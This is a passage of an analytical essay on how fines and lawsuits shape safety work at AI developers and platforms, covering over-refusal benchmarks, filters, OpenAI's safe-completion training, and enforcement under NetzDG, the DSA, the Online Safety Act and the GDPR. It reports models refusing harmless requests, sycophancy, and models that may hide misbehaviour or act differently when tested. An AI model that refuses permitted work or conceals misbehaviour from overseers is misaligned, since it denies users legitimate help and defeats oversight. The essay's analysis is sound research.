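*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still described shallow safety training as the known condition of current models. Its method trains the model to assess the conversation and commit to a decision before it replies. To see where the training had taken effect, the researchers compared the trained and untrained models' probabilities for each token. The differences were spread over the assessment and peaked around the decision, rather than clustering in the first few words. Overwriting the decision made the reply safer or less safe accordingly, which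 suggests that the assessment influenced the reply.

Refusing and recognising harm also seem to be partly separate inside a model. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) cites earlier research which found that models encode refusal separately from their assessment of how harmful a request is. If so, a developer under pressure could make a model refuse more often without improving its ability to recognise danger.

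### How often models refuse harmless requests

Researchers measure over-refusal with collections of harmless questions that look suspicious. Over-refusal has nearly disappeared on XSTest, an older collection. The six models Jordan tested in August 2026 refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of its questions. Their refusal rates on FalseReject, a newer and harder set, ranged from 15.2% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash to 45.2% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

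Jordan also separated the model's own refusals from requests that the company's filter had stopped. On a third set, OR-Bench-Hard, Claude Opus 5 failed to answer 23.6% of the questions, and the filter accounted for 73.7% of those failures. A user sees only that Claude won't answer, but the distinction matters for judging what a developer has invested in, because most of that score reflects the filter rather than the model.

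Specialists can have harmless requests refused much more often. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models sets of three protein-design tasks that differed only in how dangerous the protein was. The harmless version involved an ordinary human protein, and the riskiest involved a toxin or a tightly controlled pathogen. Some models refused none of the harmless tasks, while Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, refused 91.5% of them.

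Versions 4.5 and 4.6 of Claude Opus refused about a third of the harmless tasks, while version 4.7 refused 76.6%. All three refused every one of the riskiest tasks, so the tightening had no measurable benefit on this test. Weidener and colleagues work for a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and ran into such refusals themselves, so they have a stake in the findings. Their riskiest tasks also had a legitimate research purpose, so refusing all of them isn't obviously right. Grok 4.20, a model from xAI, refused 81.7% of the riskiest tasks and only 3% of the harmless ones, so a model can be fairly strict without refusing many harmless tasks.

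Filters can make a model less useful to users, enough to lower its scores on general tests of ability. Anthropic runs automated checks on every request to Fable 5 and may pass blocked requests to a less capable model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a newsletter article, reports that Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% in independent testing affected by its safeguards.

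Customer complaints can lead companies to change their safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic apologised after a backlash over Fable 5's safeguards against using it to develop advanced language models. The company agreed to make those safeguards visible to users, but warned that false alarms might increase as it refined them. A company at risk of a fine would have to weigh such complaints against the penalty, much as social media platforms do when they remove lawful posts.

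### When refusals cost too much

OpenAI's move away from plain refusal training shows a developer investing in a better method because the drawbacks of the crude one had become too great. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem by asking o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse, what battery, current and wiring would ignite a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. When the request read like an engineering exercise, o3 gave full details. When it began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance", o3 refused, although the request was for the same information. Training had taught the model to react much more to how suspicious a request sounded than to how dangerous the answer would be.

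This left OpenAI with two poor options in subjects such as virology. It could refuse nearly every question and turn away students and researchers, or it could answer anyone who sounded respectable.

The replacement, which OpenAI calls safe completion, grades the reply instead. One score, s, measures how well the reply keeps to the safety rules, from 0 for a severe violation to 1 for full compliance. Another, h, measures how helpful it is, also from 0 to 1. The model's reward in training is the product of the two:

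r = h × s

A detailed recipe for a weapon has s = 0 and earns nothing, however helpful it is. A bare refusal has s = 1 but earns only 0.1 if graders give it h = 0.1 for helpfulness. A reply that withholds the dangerous details, explains why and points to a licensed supplier might have h = 0.6 and s = 1, and so earn 0.6. This scoring therefore rewards the model for finding the most useful answer that is still safe.

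To test the method, OpenAI trained two otherwise similar models, one with safe-completion training and one with refusal training. Outside reviewers gave the safe-completion model a safety score of 0.90, against 0.87 for the refusal model. They found it more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. It did slightly worse on openly malicious requests for help with crime, though Yuan and colleagues think those extra failures were mostly minor.

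OpenAI then used safe completion in GPT-5. On biology questions whose answers could help someone cause serious harm, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers posed a moderate or high risk, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. The two models differ in many other ways, so the new training probably doesn't account for the whole difference.

In the worked example, over-refusal raised the return on research by making the filter expensive to keep, and something similar seems to have happened here. But Yuan and colleagues describe pressure from misuse and unhelpful answers, and don't mention penalties. OpenAI also didn't keep the benefit to itself. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a later paper on making refusals more constructive, describes a growing line of research on the same idea. Any of OpenAI's competitors can use that idea without having paid for the original work.

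Safe completion goes some way towards alignment, because the model has to judge the danger of answers that nobody has graded before. It wouldn't make a sycophantic model franker with a user about investing in a brother-in-law's restaurant. Its reward also depends only on the final reply, and penalising visible signs of misbehaviour in training can teach a model to hide them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which makes such hiding a particular worry.

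### In defence of filters

Filters can be worth the money even if the model underneath doesn't improve. In the worked example, a filter stops 720 people a year from being injured. Filters can also be very hard to get past. Sharma and colleagues offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten questions in a set about chemical, biological and similar weapons. After an estimated 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody had succeeded by their criteria, although some testers extracted harmful information. Nobody has yet shown that training alone can make a model this hard to misuse.

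The skills also overlap, because developers use much the same training methods to teach a model to refuse as to teach it honesty. Safe completion grew out of an OpenAI method that trained models to reason about written safety rules before answering. A company with a team for refusal training would therefore have people and tools it could choose to use to reduce sycophancy.

Work on filters has also produced research. Anthropic's second version of its classifiers uses probes, small programs that detect signs of harmful content in the model's internal activity as it writes. The probes grew out of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. They caught cases that the separate classifier missed, and they are harder to fool than a filter that checks only text. Anthropic developed them largely because it wanted a cheaper filter. Sharma and colleagues also suggest that developers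 could rewrite a classifier's rules to catch misbehaviour that starts with the model rather than the user. A probe that detects questions about nerve agents is far from a fix for a model that deceives people, but researchers can learn something from it about how the model represents harm.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, work on a measured task can make an unmeasured one easier. Rewarding the first then needn't reduce effort on the second, and the case for the reward becomes stronger. For example, teachers who drill spelling might find it easier to teach essay writing.

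How far this applies to AI probably depends on how good the filter has to be. A developer that only needs to stop one notorious answer can block a few phrases and learn almost nothing. But if it also loses customers whenever the filter blocks a legitimate request, it has to work out how to tell a nurse asking about sedatives from someone planning a poisoning, which is much closer to the problems alignment researchers work on.

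## What did fines do to content moderation?

Social media companies faced demands to suppress harmful material long before chatbots became popular, so their record gives some idea of what companies do when bad content costs them money. A platform threatened with a fine might get better at removing illegal posts, but it might also remove lawful ones to be safe. Or it might change the systems that spread posts, such as the software that ranks each user's feed. Changing the ranking software would come closest to alignment work, because it would affect posts that nobody has complained about.

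### Germany's deadlines

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) took full effect on 1 January 2018. It required social networks with more than two million users to act on complaints about content covered by 22 existing offences, including libel and calls for violence. As Heldt explains in *Reading between the lines and the numbers* (2019), a network had to remove "manifestly unlawful" content within 24 hours of a complaint and decide harder cases within seven days. The maximum fine was €50 million.

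The law fined platforms only for systematic failure to handle complaints, so leaving up one unlawful post did not lead to a fine. This weakens the incentive to delete lawful posts. Suppose a reviewer thinks a post has a one-in-ten chance of being unlawful. If the platform had to pay €10,000 for each unlawful post it left up, keeping this one would cost an expected €1,000, far more than it could earn in advertising. The reviewer would delete all such posts, though about nine in ten would be lawful. Under the actual law, an occasional honest mistake brought no fine, so a platform was safer spending its money on a competent complaints department.

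The platforms hired people to handle NetzDG complaints. By August 2018, Facebook had about 65 working at a German contractor, YouTube had about 100 and Twitter had more than 50. Twitter received 264,818 complaints in the first half of that year, or about 40 per person per working day if the team handled them all. On all three platforms, reviewers first checked a post against the company's worldwide rules and removed it everywhere if it broke them. They considered German law only if the post passed that check, and could block it in Germany alone if it broke the law there.

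Germany's Federal Office of Justice, which enforced NetzDG, issued few fines. In 2019 it fined Facebook €2 million for under-reporting the complaints it had received. In 2022 it fined the messaging service Telegram €5.125 million for lacking a proper complaints channel and a legal contact in Germany. Neither penalty was for leaving a particular post online. In 2023 the office opened a case against Twitter over alleged systematic failures. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates most of the same conduct, has applied in full since February 2024, and Germany repealed most of NetzDG that May.

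### Did the platforms remove lawful posts?

Critics of NetzDG predicted widespread overblocking. The law set fines for systematically leaving unlawful posts up but not for removing lawful ones, and reviewers had little time to apply criminal law to a joke or a quotation. In their first reports, Twitter said it had acted on only about 11% of complaints and YouTube on about 27%. Defenders of the law took this as a sign that platforms were not simply deleting every post that drew a complaint.

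The removal rates rule out the crudest kind of overblocking but establish little else. Suppose a platform receives complaints about 100 posts and removes 11 of them. If five of the 100 were illegal, it has removed at least six lawful posts. If 40 were illegal, it has left at least 29 illegal posts online. To tell these cases apart, an independent reviewer would have to judge a sample of the posts against German law, but the reports gave no access to the posts.

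Even the number of complaints depended on how a platform designed its complaint form. Twitter and YouTube put the NetzDG option in their ordinary reporting tools. Facebook put it on a separate page, linked beside its legal information, and warned users that a false statement could be a punishable offence. Facebook received 886 complaints in the first half of 2018 and 500 in the second, although it had the most users. Heldt thinks this arrangement very probably broke the law's requirement that the procedure be easy to recognise. A developer whose penalties depended on the number of users reporting harmful outputs could likewise reduce its penalties by making the report button hard to find.

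Overblocking could also have happened outside the law's statistics. Platforms applied their worldwide rules first, so they could broaden those rules to cover several countries' definitions of hate speech at once and remove posts that were lawful in most of the places where people read them. Heldt raises this possibility but doesn't find that it happened. She concludes that the feared overblocking doesn't seem to have appeared in the published numbers, which she also considers a poor basis for judging the law.

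### Hate online and attacks offline

Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2022) studied posts and crimes directly instead of relying on the companies' reports. In *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, they found that posts became less hateful after NetzDG took effect and that posts about refugees became less inflammatory. People also used the moderated platforms more, which suggests that heavy-handed deletion was not driving users away.

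To study violence, the three economists compared places where far-right social media use was common with places where it was rare, before and after the law. If online hate contributes to attacks and the law reduced it, attacks should have fallen more where more people had been seeing that hate, and they did. Anti-refugee hate crimes fell by about 1% for every standard deviation of extra far-right social media use, which is a typical gap between one place and the average.

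The effect per standard deviation is small, but valuable if it is real. The comparison works only if attacks in places with more and less far-right activity would have followed similar trends without the law. Attacks on refugees in Germany had been falling since a peak around 2016, and they may have been likely to fall more in places with the most far-right activity anyway. Still, this is better evidence about the law's benefits than removal rates are, because it measures the harm the law was ultimately meant to reduce.

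Together, the study and Heldt's account make it likely that NetzDG reduced hateful content somewhat. It is not known how many lawful posts platforms also removed because of the law. The law did not address how feeds rank posts, and the changes Heldt documents were to staffing, complaint forms and review procedures.

### When each item can cost money

American copyright law comes closer to a penalty on individual outputs. A rights holder who sues over a wilful infringement can win up to $150,000 for each work without proving any loss. Since 1998, a website that hosts users' material has been able to avoid damages by promptly removing an item after a notice that it infringes. A website that ignores the notice risks a lawsuit over a video that may earn it a few cents, while removing a lawful video usually loses it only those few cents and perhaps annoys a user.

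Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016), in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, randomly sampled more than 1,800 takedown requests from over 108 million, nearly all of them sent to Google's web search by automated systems. In about 4% of the sample, the targeted material plainly wasn't the work the sender claimed to own. Another 28% or so raised other doubts about the request's validity, for example because the use might have been lawful. Because these figures cover requests, they show how much lawful material was at risk, not how much was removed. But some of the companies the researchers interviewed said they took down doubtful material to avoid liability.

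Copyright liability also encouraged automation. YouTube built Content ID, a filter that compares each upload with a library of files supplied by rights holders. It works because a copied song closely resembles the original. YouTube had used Content ID for years before NetzDG, and in 2017 it began using machine learning to find other kinds of illegal video. The company acknowledged that an algorithm couldn't tell terrorist propaganda from critical reporting about terrorists, which is one reason it still needed its 100 reviewers.

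Companies sometimes close a service altogether. In 2018 the US Congress passed FOSTA, a law that removed part of websites' immunity for users' posts involving sex trafficking. It also made it a crime to run a website intending to promote or facilitate prostitution. Within days of the vote, the classified-advertising site Craigslist closed its whole American personals section, including the parts where people looked for friends or a spouse. It said it couldn't take the risk without endangering its other services.

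Prosecutors had brought only one case under the new crime when the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed it in 2021. The office also found that sites in this market had moved abroad, which made evidence harder to gather, although the government's seizure of the largest site, Backpage, under older laws probably contributed to the move. FOSTA threatened people with prison as well as damages, so Craigslist's reaction may have been stronger than a purely financial threat would produce. It does resemble an AI developer's least ambitious option, which is to remove a feature because that is cheaper than working out how to make it safe.

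### Fines that nobody pays

Britain's Online Safety Act allows much larger fines than NetzDG did, but so far the regulator, Ofcom, has collected very little. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a House of Lords committee, reports that by 6 October 2026 Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, totalling over £7 million. Two providers had paid their fines, which came to £135,000.

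Only two of the eleven fined operators paid, and their fines made up about 2% of the total owed. Those two fines averaged £67,500, while the other nine operators owed roughly ten times as much each. A small operator with no British assets might reasonably estimate its expected penalty at close to zero.

Ofcom has concentrated on small services that pose particular risks, most of them based overseas. To collect a fine from one, it may need a foreign court to recognise a British judgment, and then has to find somebody to serve the papers on. Some providers have deliberately incorporated where companies needn't reveal much about themselves. Griffiths thinks larger firms are more likely to pay, since they typically have assets in Britain that bailiffs can seize. That is plausible, and it would make collecting fines from the leading AI developers much easier than from an anonymous company running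 a downloaded open model.

A fined service can also end its breach without improving anything for people elsewhere, by blocking British users, taking its site down or introducing age checks. Ofcom then can't ask a court to cut it off from payments or British internet users merely because it hasn't paid its fine. Ofcom has suggested that Parliament change this, and also wants power to act against services that go offline but could easily return.

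Ofcom's dealings with X, formerly Twitter, illustrate how moderation can get faster before it gets more accurate. X now sends the regulator a quarterly report on how it handles users' reports of suspected hate and terrorist content. According to Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation*, the first one showed that X was reviewing reports faster, but Ofcom still had concerns about how effectively it took down illegal material. Review time is easy to measure, and a company can shorten it by hiring more reviewers or telling them to hurry. It is harder to check whether the reviewers make the right decisions. Holmstrom and Milgrom described the same difficulty with teachers and test scores.

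### Fining the system instead of the post

The EU has gone further than Germany did in judging how a platform works. On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Digital Services Act, none of which concerned a particular post. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) describes the decision as the first of its kind under the Act. The Commission said that X's paid blue checkmark misled users and exposed them to scams, and that its advertising archive was too opaque and unreliable for researchers to use. It also found that X had failed to give researchers access to public data.

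In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to fix its violations of the Digital Services Act. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* lists promises such as more filters for searching the advertising archive and more information about each advertisement. X has six months to carry out the plan and must submit to an independent audit, according to The Star's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026). But MLex's *X's action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission* (2026) reports that the Board for Digital Services, a group of national regulators, had found the plan inadequate overall.

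The fine did lead X to commit, at least on paper, to changing its systems. The changes should help outsiders find out what X spreads, and the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) presents them as a way to monitor the platform's risks, but they don't themselves alter what X spreads. ABC News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026) reports that X is also trying to overturn the fine in court, with the American government's support. It would be premature to count this case as a success before the six months end in January 2027.

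A newer case deals more directly with harm. On 3 December 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary view that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had failed to protect users from scam advertisements. Millions of these ads had been viewed billions of times in the EU. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) criticises Meta's overall handling of the risk. Meta had identified the risk, but it remained largely unchanged across the company's first four annual risk reports.

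The Commission suggests that Meta verify advertisers' identities, use the best evidence on scammers' tactics, train its reviewers better and exchange warnings with banks. Meta could do all this without changing how it chooses who sees which advertisements. But verifying advertisers would stop some scams that no reviewer has seen before, which deleting reported advertisements can't do. Meta can still contest the findings, and the Commission can impose a fine if it confirms them.

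### Meta's settlement over teenagers

The largest payment in this field came from American lawsuits. In October 2023, state attorneys general accused Meta of designing Facebook and Instagram to encourage compulsive use by young people, misleading the public about the risks, and illegally collecting data from children under 13. Meta settled on 26 August 2026, eight days after the trial began, without admitting wrongdoing.

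Reports give the sum as $17 billion or $18 billion, and both figures are defensible. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) covers an agreement with 51 attorneys general. Texas reached a separate settlement for over $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), and Meta (2026) includes Texas in its figure of about $18 billion. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) breaks down the main agreement from its exhibits:

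| Part of the main agreement | Total |
|---|---|
| Guaranteed payments over ten years | $11,657m |
| Payments that depend on Meta's rivals | $5,024m |
| States' legal and investigation costs | $75m |
| Separate complaints about Facebook users' data | $459m |
| Maximum | $17,215m |

Meta owes at least $12.2 billion under the main agreement, some of it for matters unrelated to teenagers. This is a large sum even for Meta, which expected to record a legal expense of about $10 billion for the quarter, but spreading the payments over ten years makes them easier to bear. The guaranteed payments come to about $1.17 billion a year. That is less than two days of advertising revenue, based on the $59.36 billion Meta earned from advertising in the second quarter of 2026.

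The settlement does require design changes, and a court can enforce them. By default, users under 18 get two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined and lose access between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can loosen these limits. Meta must hide like counts from teenagers, stop them from using filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and show prompts that interrupt long sessions. It must also let them turn off autoplay and choose a chronological feed of posts from accounts they follow.

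Most of these measures restrict access to a product that otherwise works much as before. The personalised feed remains the default, so teenagers can still spend two hours a day on posts selected to suit them before they reach the limit. Messaging and videos of at least 22 minutes don't count towards it. In *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), EPIC, an American privacy group, welcomes the pressure on Meta but argues that more is needed to deal with the underlying data practices.

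Some terms require Meta to measure how well its prompts work for heavy users and give the results to an independent auditor. To be automatically considered compliant, it must also consider whether to redesign the prompts and document its reasons. An independent foundation will study teenagers' well-being using data from users who consent. Within a year, a commercially available age-check method may mistake no more than 3% of users aged 13 to 15 for adults, and no more than 10% of those aged 16 and 17. These targets reward Meta for anything that reduces errors, including technology that doesn't exist yet. But Meta must treat anyone who declines a required extra check as a teenager, so some adults will probably lose access at midnight too.

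Making part of Meta's payment depend on its rivals addresses a problem that AI developers share. Meta loses business by being stricter than its competitors, because teenagers who reach their limit on Instagram can open TikTok. If Snap, TikTok and YouTube accept equivalent restrictions, the agreement tightens Meta's own limits. Meta may then also owe the further $5 billion, but only if the most profitable of the three must also owe the states matching sums. Meta has publicly urged TikTok and YouTube to join, even though it could cost Meta billions if they do. It may think that equal restrictions are worth the price, or it may expect them to refuse and want to be seen asking.

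The threat of damages probably gave the states much of their bargaining power, since Meta negotiated for more than two years and settled only once it was in court. The court order, rather than the payments, requires particular improvements. Most of its deadlines fall in late 2026 or 2027, so nobody can yet say whether teenagers are better off. EPIC notes that thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts continue, which gives Meta a further financial reason to reduce harm.

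### How much of this carries over to models?

Content moderation relies heavily on deletion partly because platforms mostly deal with other people's words and lack an alternative. A platform can delete an abusive post or ban its author, but it can't make the author less abusive, and new authors arrive every day. An AI developer trained the model that wrote the harmful output. If it corrects the cause, the correction applies to every conversation that uses the new version, so fixing causes ought to achieve more for a developer than it could for a platform.

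Harmful content is harder to detect when it comes from a chatbot. Anyone who saw a hateful post on Twitter could complain about it, but usually only the user sees a chatbot's reply. Copyright owners could also send millions of notices because software can recognise a copied song by comparing it with the original, but bad advice can't be detected this way.

Ranking software is the part of a platform most like an AI model, because the platform built it and chose its objective. A feed that learns to show whatever keeps people scrolling has much the same fault as a chatbot that learns to say whatever users like to hear. In Meta's case, years of litigation and a payment of at least $12.2 billion led to time limits, an optional alternative feed and some research, but the personalised feed remained the default. A chatbot company could settle a similar case by limiting how long children may talk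 to a sycophantic model, without making the model any less sycophantic.

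## Did data protection fines change how firms handle data?

Data protection is a closer parallel to AI than content moderation is, because a company decides for itself what personal data to collect, how long to keep it and how well to protect it.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. It covers any organisation that handles personal data in the EU, as well as foreign companies that sell to people there or track their behaviour. These organisations must have a legal basis for using the data, such as consent, keep it secure, and tell people what they do with it. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. The French regulator's previous maximum was €150,000 (Voss and Bouthinon-Dumas, 2021, *EU General Data Protection Regulation Sanctions in Theory and in Practice*). When the regulator fined Google that amount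 in 2014, the EU's justice commissioner called it "pocket money".

A company can break the GDPR without losing anyone's data. According to the law firm CMS's *Numbers and Figures* (2026), the most common reason for a fine is using data without a sufficient legal basis, and weak security is the third most common. In September 2026 the Irish Data Protection Commission (2026) fined Google €403 million over its use of location data, partly because Google couldn't demonstrate that one feature complied with the law.

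### How much have companies paid?

European regulators had imposed €7.1 billion in fines by January 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026). CMS counts 2,685 fines worth €6.11 billion up to March. Most of the difference seems to come from a €746 million fine on Amazon, which a court annulled that month and which is missing from CMS's list of the largest fines.

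Ireland has imposed more than half of the total, because many large technology companies have their European headquarters there. The Data Protection Commission's *Fines*, a table updated in April 2026, lists €4.04 billion in fines, of which the regulator had collected about €20 million. Eleven fines on TikTok, LinkedIn and Meta's companies, together worth €4.02 billion, were under appeal. One Facebook fine accounted for €17 million of the money collected, and much of the rest came from banks, universities and public bodies. By September, Ireland's total had risen to about €4.5 billion, but companies had still paid barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026).

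Under Irish law, a fine isn't payable until a court confirms it, and the regulator can't collect it during an appeal. LinkedIn was fined €310 million in October 2024, and two years later its case was still on its way to the Supreme Court over preliminary issues (The Irish Times, *Supreme Court to hear appeal on preliminary issues arising in LinkedIn challenge*, 2026). Google is also challenging a €403 million fine (The Irish Times, *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data*, 2026). That fine concerns conduct between 2018 and early 2020, so many of the managers responsible may have left by the time Google pays.

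A fine costs a company less if it is paid later. For a company that discounts future money at 10% a year, a €100 million fine paid in five years costs about €62 million in today's money. A one-in-three chance of overturning the fine lowers the expected cost to about €41 million, plus lawyers' fees.

Regulators and courts have sharply reduced other fines. In 2020 the UK regulator cut British Airways' fine from £183.4 million to £20 million and Marriott's from £99.2 million to £18.4 million, partly because of the pandemic, according to CPO Magazine. MediaPost's *Firm Appeals GDPR Penalty* reports that a German court cut 1&1 Telecom's fine from €9.6 million to €900,000 because it considered the company's fault minor.

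PPC Land's *Eight years of GDPR* cites an estimate by the consultancy Alliance Risk that courts have annulled or are still considering nearly 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines. This looks too low, because the Irish fines under appeal in April and Amazon's annulled fine come to about €4.8 billion, or two-thirds of the total.

The privacy campaign group noyb reports that 1.3% of cases before EU data protection authorities lead to a fine (*Only 1.3% of cases before EU DPAs result in a fine*). Some of the other cases were presumably unfounded or minor, so this isn't the probability that a company that breaks the law will be fined. But it suggests that expected penalties are much lower than the legal maximum.

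Some companies have kept breaking data protection rules despite repeated fines. CMS reports that one Spanish telecommunications company has received more than 100 fines. Clearview AI, which built a facial recognition database from photographs on the internet, had kept operating the same way despite fines from several countries, according to DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2025). In 2024 the Dutch regulator fined it another €30.5 million and threatened further penalties if it didn't stop. The regulator also began investigating whether it could hold Clearview's managers personally liable.

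### What happens to the share price

A fine can cost a company's shareholders more than the sum it pays. Ford, Al-Nemrat and colleagues, in *The Impact of GDPR Infringement Fines on the Market Value of Firms*, studied 25 announcements of fines on listed companies, all from 2019. For each company, they used the previous 120 trading days to estimate how its shares usually moved with the market. The difference between the actual return and the predicted one is the abnormal return:

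abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

α is the share's usual drift and β is how strongly it responds to the market. Suppose α is zero and β is 1.2. If the market rises by 1%, the share should rise by 1.2%. If the share falls by 0.5% instead, its abnormal return is −1.7%.

Over the day of the announcement and the next three trading days, the abnormal returns added up to −0.96% on average. The average fine was about €17 million, while the average loss of market value was about €1.2 billion. Alphabet, Google's parent company, accounts for well over half of the combined loss, because its value fell by €19 billion after a €50 million fine. For most of the other companies, the loss was still much larger than the fine. This reaction could be reasonable, since a fine may mean that a company has to give up a profitable use of data.

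The average fall had disappeared by the tenth trading day after the announcement. Share prices are noisy over longer periods, so the study could have missed a small lasting loss. Ford and colleagues also tested ten periods and focused on the one with the largest fall, which probably makes the effect look bigger than it was. If the price recovers within a fortnight, a manager who isn't about to sell shares has little reason to worry about the fall. The study didn't examine whether the fined companies went on to handle data differently.

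### Did companies keep less data?

MIT economist Mert Demirer and three co-authors studied what companies did with their data, using records from a large cloud computing provider to follow thousands of companies from July 2015 to March 2020 (Walsh, *GDPR reduced firms’ data and computation use*). They compared companies operating in the EU with American companies that had no European customers, and left out multinationals.

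After two years under the GDPR, the European companies were storing 26% less data and doing 15% less computing than expected from the comparison with American companies. Storage fell by 40% among manufacturers and 25% among software companies, perhaps because manufacturers depend less on data and could give it up more easily. The economists estimated from these changes that the law had raised the cost of data by about 20%, with the largest increase for the smallest companies.

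Keeping less data is a crude measure, rather like removing a chatbot feature, but it also protects people against failures nobody foresaw. A hacker who finds a new way into a database can't steal records the company has deleted. In that respect, deleting data does more than a filter that recognises only known attacks. The amount of protection depends on what the companies deleted, since a parts manufacturer's stock records are much less sensitive than a telephone company's customer files.

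The study measures the effect of the whole law, including its paperwork and its limits on collecting data. Fines that companies had already received probably explain little of that effect, because regulators had imposed only about €275 million by early 2021, a year after the study's data ends. Companies may have been reacting to the threat of a 4% fine or trying to obey the law. If the threat did matter, it influenced companies before anyone knew how slowly Ireland would collect fines.

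### Fewer breaches or fewer reports?

The GDPR requires a company to tell the regulator about most data breaches within 72 hours of becoming aware of them. Researchers have found that American firms subject to the GDPR reported fewer breaches, and have argued that greater investment in security was the reason. But the number of reports also depends on how many breaches companies notice and how many of those they disclose.

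A regulator that sees only reported breaches can't tell whether a drop came from better security or from companies reporting less. Suppose a group of companies has 1,000 breaches a year and reports 60% of them, or 600. If better security reduces breaches to 800 and the reporting rate stays the same, the companies will report 480. They will also report 480 if there are still 1,000 breaches but fear of fines reduces the reporting rate to 48%.

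Breach reports also levelled off in Europe, rising only from 335 to 363 a day in DLA Piper's 2025 survey. The firm thought this was "likely indicative" of organisations becoming warier of reporting breaches, because doing so could lead to investigations, fines and compensation claims. The following year, reports rose by 22% to 443 a day, although regulators again imposed about €1.2 billion in fines. In its 2026 survey, DLA Piper suggested several possible causes for the increase, including more cyberattacks and new reporting laws, but said it wasn't clear which was responsible.

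The jump suggests that the flat numbers of earlier years were weak evidence that fines discourage reporting, since companies began reporting more without any obvious reduction in the risk of a fine. Fines could still discourage reporting. Attacks could have increased so much that reports rose even while companies disclosed a smaller share of them.

To separate the explanations, researchers need evidence that doesn't depend on companies reporting honestly. They could count breaches discovered because criminals offered the stolen data for sale. If companies reported fewer breaches but just as many of their customers' records appeared for sale, better security would be an unlikely explanation. Researchers could also check security directly. A 2019 study by Murciano-Goroff, cited by Ford and colleagues, examined the software on Californian companies' web servers after the state began requiring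 them to disclose breaches. The software became at most 2.8% newer, so the law seems to have improved this kind of security only slightly.

Companies sometimes hide breaches. In 2016 hackers stole data on 57 million Uber users and drivers while the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating an earlier breach at the company. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 and had them sign confidentiality agreements. It disclosed the breach a year later, under a new chief executive. In 2022 a jury convicted its former security chief of obstructing the FTC's investigation.

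A company tempted to do the same might expect a 10% chance of a €5 million fine if it reports a breach, and a 2% chance of a €10 million fine if it stays silent. The expected cost is €500,000 for reporting and €200,000 for silence, so silence is cheaper even though the fine for concealment is twice as large. To make reporting cheaper, the regulator would have to raise the concealment fine above €25 million, catch more than 5% of concealed breaches, or reduce fines for companies that report breaches. Regulators do punish silence. DLA Piper's 2025 survey mentions a Polish fine of €870,000 on a bank that failed to tell customers about a breach.

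A company can also avoid having to report breaches by not looking for them. The 72-hour reporting deadline starts only when the company becomes aware of a breach, so a company that spends more on detection will have more to report. An AI developer could face the same problem if its penalties depended on the incidents it disclosed. Suppose one developer searches its logs and finds 300 conversations in which its model encouraged self-harm, while another with an equally dangerous model doesn't search and learns of only five through complaints. If each known conversation carries the same penalty, the developer that searched will pay 60 times as much. If it then stopped searching, its alignment researchers would lose the information they need most.

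A proposed change to the reporting rules would make breach counts even harder to interpret. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed requiring companies to notify regulators only of breaches likely to pose a high risk to people. If that becomes law, reports should fall sharply even if security doesn't improve.

### Buying security without using it

Even a real increase in security spending may not protect anyone. *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block, D'Arcy and Kelley, 2017) examines more than 5,000 American hospitals and 938 data breaches between 2005 and 2013. It distinguishes substantive adoption of security measures, where a hospital makes them part of its daily work, from symbolic adoption, where it acquires them mainly to look responsible.

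For example, a hospital might buy software that records who opens each patient's file. The software protects patients only if somebody reviews the records and asks about suspicious access, such as a porter reading a celebrity's test results, but the hospital can tell an inspector that it has the software either way.

Angst and colleagues found that having more security technology didn't by itself reduce breaches. Security investments were less effective in the hospitals they classed as symbolic adopters, which were also more likely to suffer a breach. But they classified hospitals using a statistical model based on characteristics such as size, age and ownership, not by observing staff, and smaller or older hospitals may have been more vulnerable for other reasons. The result is good evidence that buying security products isn't enough, but weaker evidence that the hospitals' motives explain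 the difference.

An AI company engaged in symbolic adoption could buy a respected set of safety tests, run them before every release and publish the scores, but never let a bad score delay a launch or change how it trains its models. Its spending on safety would rise, and a court might treat the tests as reasonable care. Part of Google's fine was for failing to demonstrate compliance, and fines like that give companies a reason to produce this sort of evidence. A regulator who obtains the records can still use them to see which warnings the company ignored.

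### Facebook's $5 billion penalty

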